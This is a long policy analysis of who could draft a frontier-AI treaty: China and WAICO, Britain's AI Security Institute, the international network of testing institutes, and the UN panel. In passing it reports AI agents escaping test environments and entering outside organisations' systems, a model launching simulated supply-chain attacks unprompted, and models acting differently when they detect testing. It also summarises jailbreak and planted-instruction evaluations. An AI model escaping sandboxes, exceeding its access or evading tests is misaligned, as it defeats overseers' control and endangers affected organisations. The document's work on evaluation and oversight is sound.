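China has people who build frontier models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) ranks Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, third on the Vals Index, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models. That is one index in one month, and newer American models have appeared since, but China could still bring far more technical expertise than the Council of Europe or the Commission to an argument about where to set a threshold. Kimi K3 is also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model and modify it. Alibaba's open Qwen models have had nearly a billion downloads, so a treaty written without Chinese engineers would miss many of the systems in use.

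China has real support among developing countries, partly because of American policy. Blablová notes that China can look like the steadier partner when Washington's rules on foreign access to Anthropic's models change so quickly. WAICO's signatories include Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya, none of which is a client state of Beijing. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. Xinhua, as the state news agency, had good reason to choose that line, but Guterres also said that every nation needed a seat at the table.

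Loss of control is also a serious concern in official Chinese texts. The initiative has included language on human control since 2023, and a government-backed safety framework, revised in September 2025, treats AI escaping human control as a risk that developers should plan for. At the 2026 conference, Xi called for laws, technological monitoring and emergency response systems. Chatham House interprets the official position as opposing AI that trains itself into a superintelligence beyond human control. After the incidents in which agents left their test environments, loss of control is probably the subject on which a Chinese draft would start closest to what Western safety researchers want.

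Beijing's support for the UN as the forum is harder to assess. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, describes WAICO as an independent body outside the UN system, whereas the 2023 initiative referred to discussing a new institution within that system. China's official position is that the two are compatible. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) presents WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and Klerk.ru reports that WAICO will treat the UN as its central platform. The IAEA gives this position some support, since it is also an independent agency with ties to the UN. But the United States, which proposed the IAEA and became the depositary of its Statute (the government that keeps the treaty and records who has joined), accepted Vienna as its headquarters, whereas China proposed WAICO, hosts it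 and is its depositary.

### Distrust abroad

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, writing for CEIAS, sees WAICO as part of a strategy to build parallel institutions led by Beijing. His main objection is to "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state decides how to run its own digital space, which he thinks frees governments from human rights law. He also says China prefers UN processes in which only governments negotiate to those that include companies and NGOs. That preference is less distinctively Chinese than he suggests, since the democracies that negotiated the European convention in Strasbourg also closed their drafting group to civil society. His human rights objection is stronger, because a Chinese first draft would be unlikely to contain anything like Article 16 of that convention, and Western governments would have to argue for adding it.

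Washington's distrust has more to do with power. In his speech attacking European regulation at the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance also warned governments against partnerships with authoritarian regimes. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and has assembled Pax Silica, a group of partners meant to secure AI supply chains. The Azerbaijani newspaper Zerkalo reports that the European Commission signed up to it on behalf of the whole EU. China then invited the Commission to join WAICO as well, and in October 2026 the Commission briefed national experts on the offer.

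Chinese officials answer that the other side is doing the excluding. At the Shanghai conference, Xi warned against stretching the idea of national security too far, which The Business Times took as a rebuke to American policy. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China founded WAICO to build consensus and prevent a new "intelligence divide" between countries, according to 吳's *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與*. A commentary in the state-run *Economic Daily* argued in November that cooperation could not wait because governance lagged behind the technology, governance institutions were fragmented and developing countries had too little representation. An analysis by a Chinese research institute, summarised in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, draws a starker contrast between an open, inclusive Chinese path and an American one of export controls and small blocs.

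Some Chinese voices leave more room for cooperation with the United States. Tsinghua CISS (2026), a security studies centre in Beijing, devoted part of a July discussion of WAICO to whether the two countries could work together on it. In a November *People's Daily* article, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO (UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). The invitation came ahead of the APEC summit in Shenzhen, which President Trump was due to attend, and two months after the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI.

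An invitation to join an organisation is less attractive if its rules are already written. The eight states behind the IAEA Statute eventually had to let others help draft it. China would probably have to make a similar concession before the United States or the European Union took its invitations seriously.

China also signed neither of the two main appeals of autumn 2026, the Call for Control and the Paris Call. Both are non-binding and came from European governments, so this is weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept limits in a treaty. It had signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and the Paris summit statement of February 2025, which the United States refused to sign. Still, signing at least one of the 2026 appeals would have strengthened China's case for leading the drafting of an agreement on frontier AI.

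### Who checks Chinese models

Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The accompanying standard deals largely with unlawful and politically sensitive content. Chatham House concludes that "human control" in China effectively means control by party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. This may matter little for the danger of an AI system that no one can stop, because a model that the regulator could not control would be beyond everyone else's control too. It matters a great deal for verification, which means checking by agreed methods that parties keep their commitments, because no court, parliament or newspaper in China could be counted on to expose a false official report.

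Foreign testing is therefore important, but it has been limited. CEIAS cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Because Kimi K3's weights are open, a foreign laboratory can download and examine the model without Moonshot's permission, which it cannot do with a closed American model. But it can do so only after release, when anyone can also strip out the safeguards, and it learns nothing about the models Chinese companies use only internally. Even this access may shrink. Chatham House, citing the *Financial Times*, writes that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models' weights.

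The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to an AI safety institute. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. It introduced itself abroad around the Paris summit of February 2025, and its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Much of its purpose is to give foreign institutes a Chinese body to talk to.

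The testing takes place inside its member institutions. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks, with a report on tests of models for dangers such as cyberattacks and self-replication. The report found that no model had crossed the framework's red lines. Outsiders can read the methods, but a state-backed laboratory both chose the red lines and ran the tests.

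CnAISDA has limited official links abroad. Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of safety institutes in November 2024 without China. CnAISDA's foreign contacts have been mainly through conferences, including the yearly one in Shanghai, and expert dialogues with Western scientists.

### What China could draft

China has more technical capacity than either European candidate, though foreign governments can check only part of what it reports. It has considerable legitimacy among developing countries, and 38 states have signed up to its organisation, WAICO. However, WAICO's mandate covers cooperation and standards, and nothing in the published descriptions of the WAICO agreement would authorise it to negotiate limits on frontier models. Because China is one of the two powers whose companies the treaty would have to bind, it cannot be neutral and would be a poor choice as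 host or chair. For any other candidate, access to the major AI powers means access to China as well as the United States.

China would fit best as one of two lead drafters, with the United States as the other, since each would reject a text the other had written alone. Chinese laboratories could also supply part of the technical annex, provided that foreign experts could rerun their tests. Once WAICO has its own staff, it might train officials in the many member states that have no one able to apply the annex.

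## The United Kingdom since 2023: from the Bletchley summit to the G20 presidency

In November 2023 Britain got the United States and China to sign the same text on the dangers of frontier AI, something neither the Council of Europe nor the EU has done. Three years later its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an "honest broker" for global AI rules. In between, Britain built one of the world's best government bodies for testing AI, and learned how much that body depends on American companies and the US government.

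### The Bletchley summit

In September 2023 the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that governments, universities and companies would have to work together on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s calls to action to address AI revolution*. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Russia was absent, but the hundred or so participants included ministers from 28 countries, among them India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, along with EU officials, heads of AI companies and a few academics.

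China was the most disputed invitee. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged Sunak to withdraw the invitation. He answered that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include every leading AI power. The United States had tightened its chip controls against China only two weeks before the summit, but still sent Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Vice President Kamala Harris. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology.

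The way Sunak divided the meeting probably helped. China took part on the first day, when all the governments met. On the second day a smaller group of like-minded governments and companies, without China, agreed that states should help to test new models before and after release. American officials could therefore appear beside Chinese ones without having to share any testing work with them.

The Bletchley Declaration was also narrow in subject. It concentrates on highly capable general-purpose models and what might go wrong if people misuse them for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or if developers lose control of them. The signatories accepted that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ with national circumstances and law. Officials had settled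 the wording in advance, and the British government published it on the first day of the summit.

The Bletchley Declaration has no binding duties, no thresholds, no body to check compliance and nothing on military AI or chip exports, so it leaves out nearly everything a treaty would have to settle. Neither the United States nor China had to change any policy to sign it. When Britain co-hosted the next summit with South Korea in May 2024, ministers signed a statement that committed them to work on thresholds for severe risks. China attended but did not sign. There could be several reasons for this, but it fits the view that the two powers agreed at Bletchley because the declaration required very little of them. Britain showed in 2023 that it could bring them together and find wording both could accept, but it has not shown that it can get them to accept limits.

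### The AI Security Institute

Sunak used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a task force with £100 million in initial funding. The Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress crime and national security. By then it had more than 100 technical staff, some of whom had worked at the leading AI companies. That is a large technical staff for a government body of this kind, though far smaller than those of the companies whose models it tests.

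The institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to evaluate their models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The agreements are voluntary, but they have given the institute unusual access. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, write that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

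Its evaluation of the first of these, Claude Mythos Preview, came out in April 2026. The testers had built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so the result is weaker evidence of what the model could do against a well-protected company. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters that the evaluation had made many other governments want to learn from the institute.

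Two later cases bear more directly on loss of control. After Anthropic admitted that its agents had got into outside organisations' systems, the institute published an account of what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The Next Web reported in September that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra carried out a simulated supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they trust) in 29.2% of runs without being asked. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3%.

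A technical annex needs this kind of work. The staff design their own tests, run them on models that the public cannot yet use, and publish results that are unfavourable to the developers. An annex based on such tests could set limits by what a model does, whereas the EU presumes systemic risk from the amount of computing used to train it. The institute cannot yet offer a threshold that other governments have accepted, and it would take a good deal of argument to turn a rate of 29.2% in one simulation into one.

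The institute also has some experience of international drafting. It convened the more than 100 experts who wrote the International AI Safety Report, and over thirty governments, including China's, nominated members of the advisory panel. The report summarises the science and makes no policy recommendations, which is probably one reason so many governments were willing to nominate someone.

### A model the institute did not see

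Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited set of approved partners on 1 September 2026. In the following days the *Financial Times* reported that the company had declined to give the institute the model for testing before release, although similar American organisations had received it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of the pre-release evaluation of one of its models.

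It seems fairly certain that the institute did not get the model. A British official explicitly told the newspaper so, and when IT Pro asked, the Cabinet Office did not deny it and pointed out that the institute had just tested Astra. Anthropic's reason is much less clear. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the newspaper's account in Russian, some officials in London suspected that the Trump administration had asked for the refusal but had no confirmation. Anthropic declined to comment on the decision. It had said earlier that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

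The suspicion looked more plausible by the end of the month. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American testers had finished with them. If the report is right, Britain would still see the models, but later. The delay would matter because a test is more likely to change what a company ships if it happens before release.

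Burnham's government responded by asking for more, telling developers in late September that it expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, as Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* (2026) reports. It threatened to legislate if they did not provide it. A law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not make Washington permit a model's export, as the June cutoff of foreign users had shown. The Labour MP Emily Darlington, quoted in The National, concluded that Britain will not get access to things that the American or Chinese giants want to keep from it.

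### Four changes of position

Britain has alternated between siding with the United States and siding with other middle powers, sometimes within a single month. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. The government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The criticism had some merit, but refusing to sign left Britain with only the United States on its side, against about sixty signatories.

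In April 2026 Kendall announced that Britain would work with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, and in July would publish its best practice on evaluating models. She added that this should not weaken the country's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States. One reason was that five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters.

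Burnham took office in July. Britain did not sign the Call for Control, which more than twenty countries launched on 21 September. The next day Burnham addressed the General Assembly. Hughes's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* quotes his central promise to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" that would secure transparency and access and make AI development safe. Britain would pursue this through its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Burnham said the plan would bring together other countries' initiatives, including Norway's.

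Press accounts made Burnham's proposal sound firmer than it was. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats Politico's description of a "global AI agreement". Burnham's own phrase was "principles and standards", and he used it again three weeks later in his *PM statement to the House of Commons* (Burnham, 2026), where he spoke of "work towards agreeing" them. Neither phrase commits Britain to a treaty. AP's *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded* describes an effort to persuade other countries to adopt rules on transparency and model access, and then to get technology companies to sign on.

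A few hours before Burnham spoke, President Trump told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme of control for AI. The two leaders met in New York that day. Burnham's account of the meeting to the Commons covers Ukraine, the Middle East and the Falkland Islands but not AI, and 10 Downing Street's *PM meeting with President Trump of the United States* (2026) doesn't mention AI either. Such summaries omit a lot, but Burnham would have had good reason to mention any American interest he had won in his main foreign initiative.

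In October, Britain turned back towards the middle powers, renewing a partnership with Canada on the science of AI safety that dates from May 2024. According to the text carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the two countries agree to develop compatible security standards, exchange findings on frontier capabilities and testing methods, and look into staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They would share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The agreement creates no duties for companies. Its most useful contribution to a wider treaty would be a standard that two governments had tried out in practice. The Five Eyes channel makes the arrangement harder to extend to other countries and impossible to extend to China.

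Burnham also joined the video meeting on 9 November at which President Macron presented the Paris Call. Britain has very probably signed it, as have American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but Britain has still not signed the Call for Control. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan listed Britain as a participant in the meeting but not among the six signatory states it named, and noted that others could still join. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) mentions the institute's expertise and the G20 but no signature. However, the list that the Dutch government published the next day, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), includes the United Kingdom, as well as Japan and Sierra Leone, which were also missing from Al Bayan's list. Most likely, all three added their names just after the first list went out.

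Most recently, on 30 November, Burnham set out new principles on AI safety before a committee of MPs. According to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he read from a letter the institute had sent him the day before. The institute's staff warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development, though how far it would go was highly uncertain. Burnham called the day the start of a new conversation about AI. Few heads of government get such advice from their own testers, and it may lead him to go further in his G20 plans than the language of September.

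### What a G20 presidency allows

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its presidency passes to a different member each year, and Britain follows the United States. The presiding government chooses the priorities, chairs the meetings of officials and ministers, invites guests and prepares the first draft of the leaders' declaration. Burnham will host the leaders in Manchester. The presidency is attractive to a government that wants to convene talks on AI, because officials from the United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia already attend G20 meetings.

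The presidency gives Britain no power to make law. The G20 has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Its declarations are not binding, and by custom they need every member's agreement. In 2019, under Japan's presidency, the leaders endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, with Trump and Xi both present. That is encouraging for Burnham's "principles", but it also shows that such principles may have little effect.

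Tax offers a better precedent for a treaty. In February 2015 the G20's finance ministers backed a mandate to negotiate a convention against corporate tax avoidance. About a hundred governments then worked on it at the OECD and finished the text in November 2016. China signed in 2017, and the United States never did. A G20 presidency can start a treaty and hand the drafting to a body with staff, but only if members are willing to give the mandate, and for AI the American president has already objected publicly. A British presidency could go ahead anyway, roughly as South Africa did in November 2025, when the other leaders adopted a declaration at a summit that the United States had boycotted. But an agreement on frontier AI reached this way would leave out the country that hosts most of the leading developers.

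The presidency also lasts only one year. If officials spend it agreeing how to test models and report serious incidents, the result could later become an annex to an international agreement. If they try to negotiate a general agreement on the control of AI, they will probably produce only a paragraph in a communiqué.

### The case for British leadership

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate and that Britain should take the lead, above all on AI security. It notes that Britain was conspicuously missing from the Call for Control, whose signatories include Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The argument is sound on technical capacity. Most of those governments have nothing like Britain's AI Security Institute and would gain from a partner that can tell them what a new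 model does.

Britain is weaker on neutrality. Burnham supported his claim to be an honest broker by calling Britain "America's closest ally". On the same trip he launched a partnership with the US Department of War on AI and autonomous systems, which 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* presents as a way to strengthen both countries' technological edge. China's negotiators could hardly treat him as impartial after that. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, suggested that the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly because of the institute's special access to American models. He thought Britain could have signed the Norwegian–Finnish text anyway. The events of September support him, because Britain did not sign and the White House reportedly still asked companies to withhold their models from it.

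Britain also has no law on frontier AI. Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. By October 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still only considering a legal duty to report serious incidents. In a House of Lords debate in June (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), a peer asked when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe convention it had signed nearly two years before. The minister who replied gave no date and defended regulation sector by sector. The government will therefore have trouble asking others for binding commitments.

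Having no AI Act gives Britain one advantage with American companies and officials, since it avoids the main complaint that Washington makes against the European Commission. That advantage would shrink if Burnham carried out his threat to legislate. Even so, a modest statute on testing and incident reporting would probably help him more than it hurt, because it would give other governments a working text to criticise.

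### What Britain could draft

Britain has more proven testing capacity than any candidate discussed so far except China, and foreigners can check its published results more easily than China's. But that capacity depends on the consent of a few American companies and, it seems, of their government. Britain will have little legitimacy until the G20 or another body gives it a mandate. It has good access to Washington and got a Chinese vice-minister to attend the Bletchley summit, but it has too many defence and intelligence ties to the United States to be neutral.

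The UK is best suited to drafting the technical annex on testing and incident reporting, ideally with experts from countries outside the Five Eyes, including China, who can rerun the tests. It could also convene the first round of talks in 2027, limited to that subject. To lead the drafting of the main text, it would need a partner that Beijing trusts. The IAEA Statute is a loose precedent, since it began as a British draft that the Soviet Union later helped to revise.

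## The network of AI safety institutes since 2024

Britain also coordinates a group of testers from ten governments who are trying to agree on how to examine AI models. It has run three joint tests and published a first set of common methods, probably the closest governments have come to writing a technical annex together.

### Ten members and a new name

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, governments released a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. On 21 November, ten AI safety institutes and similar offices met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the membership has not changed since. Their *Mission Statement* (2024) describes them as "technical organisations" and sets out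 plans for research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of other countries. It mentions no budget, secretariat or staff for the network, so the work seems to fall to the institutes' own employees.

China is the most important country outside the network. India is not a member either, nor is Brazil or any other Latin American country, and Kenya is the only African member.

The US member has changed most. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as a pivot away from "safety". The centre still evaluates frontier models for the federal government, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI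 Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). In May 2026 NIST gave new goals to the consortium of more than 280 organisations that it had founded alongside the institute. One is to promote the use of American AI, although NIST is also restarting a group on chemical and biological security.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network may also have changed its name because the Trump administration would be more comfortable staying in a network about measurement, but this is only an inference from the dates.

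### What the joint tests found

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot test in November 2024. A larger test, published in February 2025, examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes took about 700 prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and jailbreaking, and translated most of them into nine other languages. Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on these prompts. A third model graded the answers, and native speakers checked the grades.

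On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%, and most languages scored slightly below English. However, the automatic grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Usually, the grader had accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

The reviewers also found that some test questions depended on local law. One prompt used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test whether models would help violate copyright. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a helpful answer would not violate copyright there. A treaty that relied on tests of "illegal" help would have the same problem.

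The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, and the United States did not take part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of personal data, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent passed if it refused a harmful request, ignored a malicious instruction planted in a file, or asked for clarification when a task was unclear (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). The two agents tested passed about 46% and 23% of the time.

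Those rates overstate the danger in one way, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some scenarios, could not use the tools. In Farsi, the rates sometimes understated the danger. Canadian reviewers concluded that agents looked safer in some Farsi tasks because they lacked the skill to finish carrying out malicious instructions. The reviewers expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

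The British institute led the cybersecurity tests, which Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran on two open models. The testers gave the models 119 hacking puzzles, 40 of them in a version prepared by the US centre, although the centre was absent. They then varied one setting at a time to see whether the results changed.

Changing the agent's instructions, removing one of its tools or doubling the amount of text it could process made little difference to the results. The exception was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on the easier set of puzzles fell by 39%, while the other model's hardly changed. (The report's summary has the two models the wrong way round.) Korean testers tried eleven temperatures with another model on the fraud tasks and saw no significant effect. On about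 half of the easier puzzles, the same model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. Five attempts reduced the uncertainty about as much as ten.

Some failures had little to do with the models. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts on the easier set and 40% of the other's. One puzzle's instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The testers were cooperating and the puzzles were inexpensive and well known, so two governments that distrust each other would probably do worse.

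The members did not share the work equally. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, traced each institute's part in the three exercises and found no later exercise that had been published. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, but there is no record that it ran a model in any exercise. There is no record that Canada did either, so national wealth does not fully explain the gap, and the documents do not show whether either country chose its role. Still, an annex from this network would rest mostly on methods from a few rich countries, and the exercises' automatic graders did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

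### The July 2026 guidance

The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document is for independent evaluators and builds on earlier NIST guidance. It recommends that evaluators decide in advance what they want to measure, test each item several times, and check automatic graders against human ones. They should tune a model's settings on one set of tasks and report results only from another. It also recommends keeping full logs and recording the model version, the settings, the company that hosted the model and whether its safeguards were on. Another institute could use these records to repeat the test.

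The exclusions matter more for a treaty. The members left out tests of agents, tests of safeguards, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way. The 2026 incidents were of the kind left out, since they involved agents that did things nobody had asked for. The members also left out how to interpret results, although in 2024 they had planned to develop shared approaches to this. A threshold is an interpretation, since it sets the score at which a government must act. The members intend to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

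### No mandate to negotiate

The network could not draft a treaty because its members are technical offices that cannot commit their governments to legal duties. Its guidance is not binding, even on its ten members. The members also have very different powers at home. The European Commission can fine developers, while the British institute relies on voluntary agreements. The US centre answers to a president who has rejected global control of AI.

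Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that AI changes too fast for one central body and that overlapping networks can adapt more quickly. This is persuasive for test methods, where members of the institutes' network went from a pilot to agreed guidance in under two years. It is less persuasive for limits on frontier models, because a company or government that dislikes a result can ignore it. The network's methods would need a treaty or national laws to give them force.

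### A threshold clause

Diplomats drafting a rule on cyberattacks might write that no party shall allow the release of a model that can carry out a serious attack on its own. Everyone could sign that, and no two laboratories would apply it in the same way. A technical annex might instead say something like this, with numbers that are only examples:

> A model reaches the threshold if it completes the reference attack without human help in more than 20% of attempts. Testers shall first tune the model's settings on other tasks, then make at least 100 attempts with the developer's safeguards switched off, and discard any attempt in which the test environment broke down. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate must lie above 20%. A second institute shall repeat the test from the full record.

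A test with few attempts leaves a model's success rate very uncertain. In Britain's simulated attack on a company network, one model succeeded in 3 out of 10 attempts. By standard statistics, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which is too wide a range to tell whether it had reached the threshold. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the range would narrow to about 21–40%, enough to conclude that it had.

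The rule about tuning prevents a government from keeping its own model under the threshold by choosing an unfavourable temperature, which it could do while honestly reporting every step. The 39% drop in the joint test shows how large the effect might be. Testing with the safeguards off gives the result for an attacker who gets round them. That is the right assumption for an open-weight model, whose users can remove the safeguards, but an American company would argue that it is unfair to a closed model.

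The 20% threshold is a political choice, and testers can only explain what it means. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten falls well below it, yet has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If an attacker can fail repeatedly with little consequence, 20% may be far too lenient. Models also sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test, a weakness that no wording of the clause can fix yet. The network's guidance treats detecting this awareness, when the model doesn't state it, as an open research problem.

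The network could also draft the form governments would use to report incidents. Most of the fields would come from the network's rules on test records: the model version, the settings, the safeguards in use, the tools and internet access the agent had, and the logs. The drafters would have to state that an escape during testing counts as an incident, since the 2026 cases happened during testing. Some governments and companies already want this kind of work from the network. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, reports that the signatories of the Paris Call agreed to use the network's work in a common evaluation framework and to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats.

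### Whether to admit China

The example clause would reach Chinese developers only if Beijing accepted the test, and China has had no part in designing the network's methods. The network could easily have included a Chinese institute in its two larger exercises. Both covered Mandarin and used public test sets and mostly open-weight models, and the institutes published detailed reports on both. China's counterpart, CnAISDA, could have run the Mandarin tasks and compared its results with Singapore's, as Australia did in the language test.

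The security objections apply to a different kind of test. The Canadian institute recommends "selective disclosure", under which evaluators describe their methods but withhold data on cyberattacks, ways to bypass safeguards, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Publishing such data could help attackers, and developers might train their models on it, which would spoil the test. Institutes that test unreleased American models learn where those models are weak, and companies would probably stop giving voluntary access if the findings reached Beijing. The US centre would probably object first, because its government is competing with China.

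A reference attack would have to stay secret for the same reasons, which conflicts with the rule that a second institute must repeat the test. If that institute were Chinese and the model American, each side would have to show the other something it would rather hide. This problem is unsolved and affects any frontier-AI treaty, whoever drafts it.

Kerry and colleagues expected the deepest cooperation among like-minded countries and only narrow common ground with China. They wrote in February 2025, before the agent escapes and the US–China talks agreed in 2026, but their point about depth still seems right, and it is a reason to link China to the network rather than make it a full member. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, proposes connecting the institutes with the UN's scientific panel, so that more countries help decide what to measure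 and how. She doesn't mention China there, but China belongs to the UN and supports the panel, so its scientists could comment on methods through the panel without seeing sensitive tests.

As a smaller step, a Chinese institute and a network member could separately test the same open-weight model on the same public tasks and then exchange full logs. This would show whether they can get the same scores. Beijing might still refuse, since it objects to "exclusive groups" and has founded its own organisation in Shanghai.

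### Its place in the drafting

The members have more experience testing frontier models across borders than any other candidate, though their agreed guidance does not yet cover agents. They have little legitimacy outside the countries that founded the network. The network can't be neutral because it includes the United States and leaves out China, and its access to Washington depends on a US centre that skipped the largest joint test.

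The network is best suited to supplying the technical annexes on test methods, thresholds and incident reports. It should offer negotiators several possible thresholds, with the likely errors of each, and let them choose. Someone else would have to convene the states and write the main text. Chinese experts would need to check the annexes before the Chinese government could be expected to accept them.

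## The United Nations since 2024: scientific panel, global dialogue and the consensus rule

Unlike the testing network, the United Nations has 193 member states, a charter and long practice in making treaties. Since 2024 it has created two bodies for AI, neither of which has a mandate to negotiate anything. For more than a decade it has hosted talks on one military use of AI, weapons that choose their own targets. Those talks are the closest available guide to what would happen if governments asked the UN for a frontier-AI treaty.

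### What the 2025 mandate allows

Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI in 2023, and it reported in September 2024. It argued that the technology "cannot be left to the whims of markets alone", as quoted in The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Its first request was for a group of scientists modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports are the standard reference on climate science. It did not recommend a new AI agency. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. In the compact, governments decided to set up the scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, but they took another eleven months to agree the terms.

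The UN General Assembly set those terms in a resolution of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They publish one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs when they see a need. They may therefore explain what a threshold would cover, but recommending one would strain their mandate. They work by "synthesizing and analysing existing research", so they do not test models themselves.

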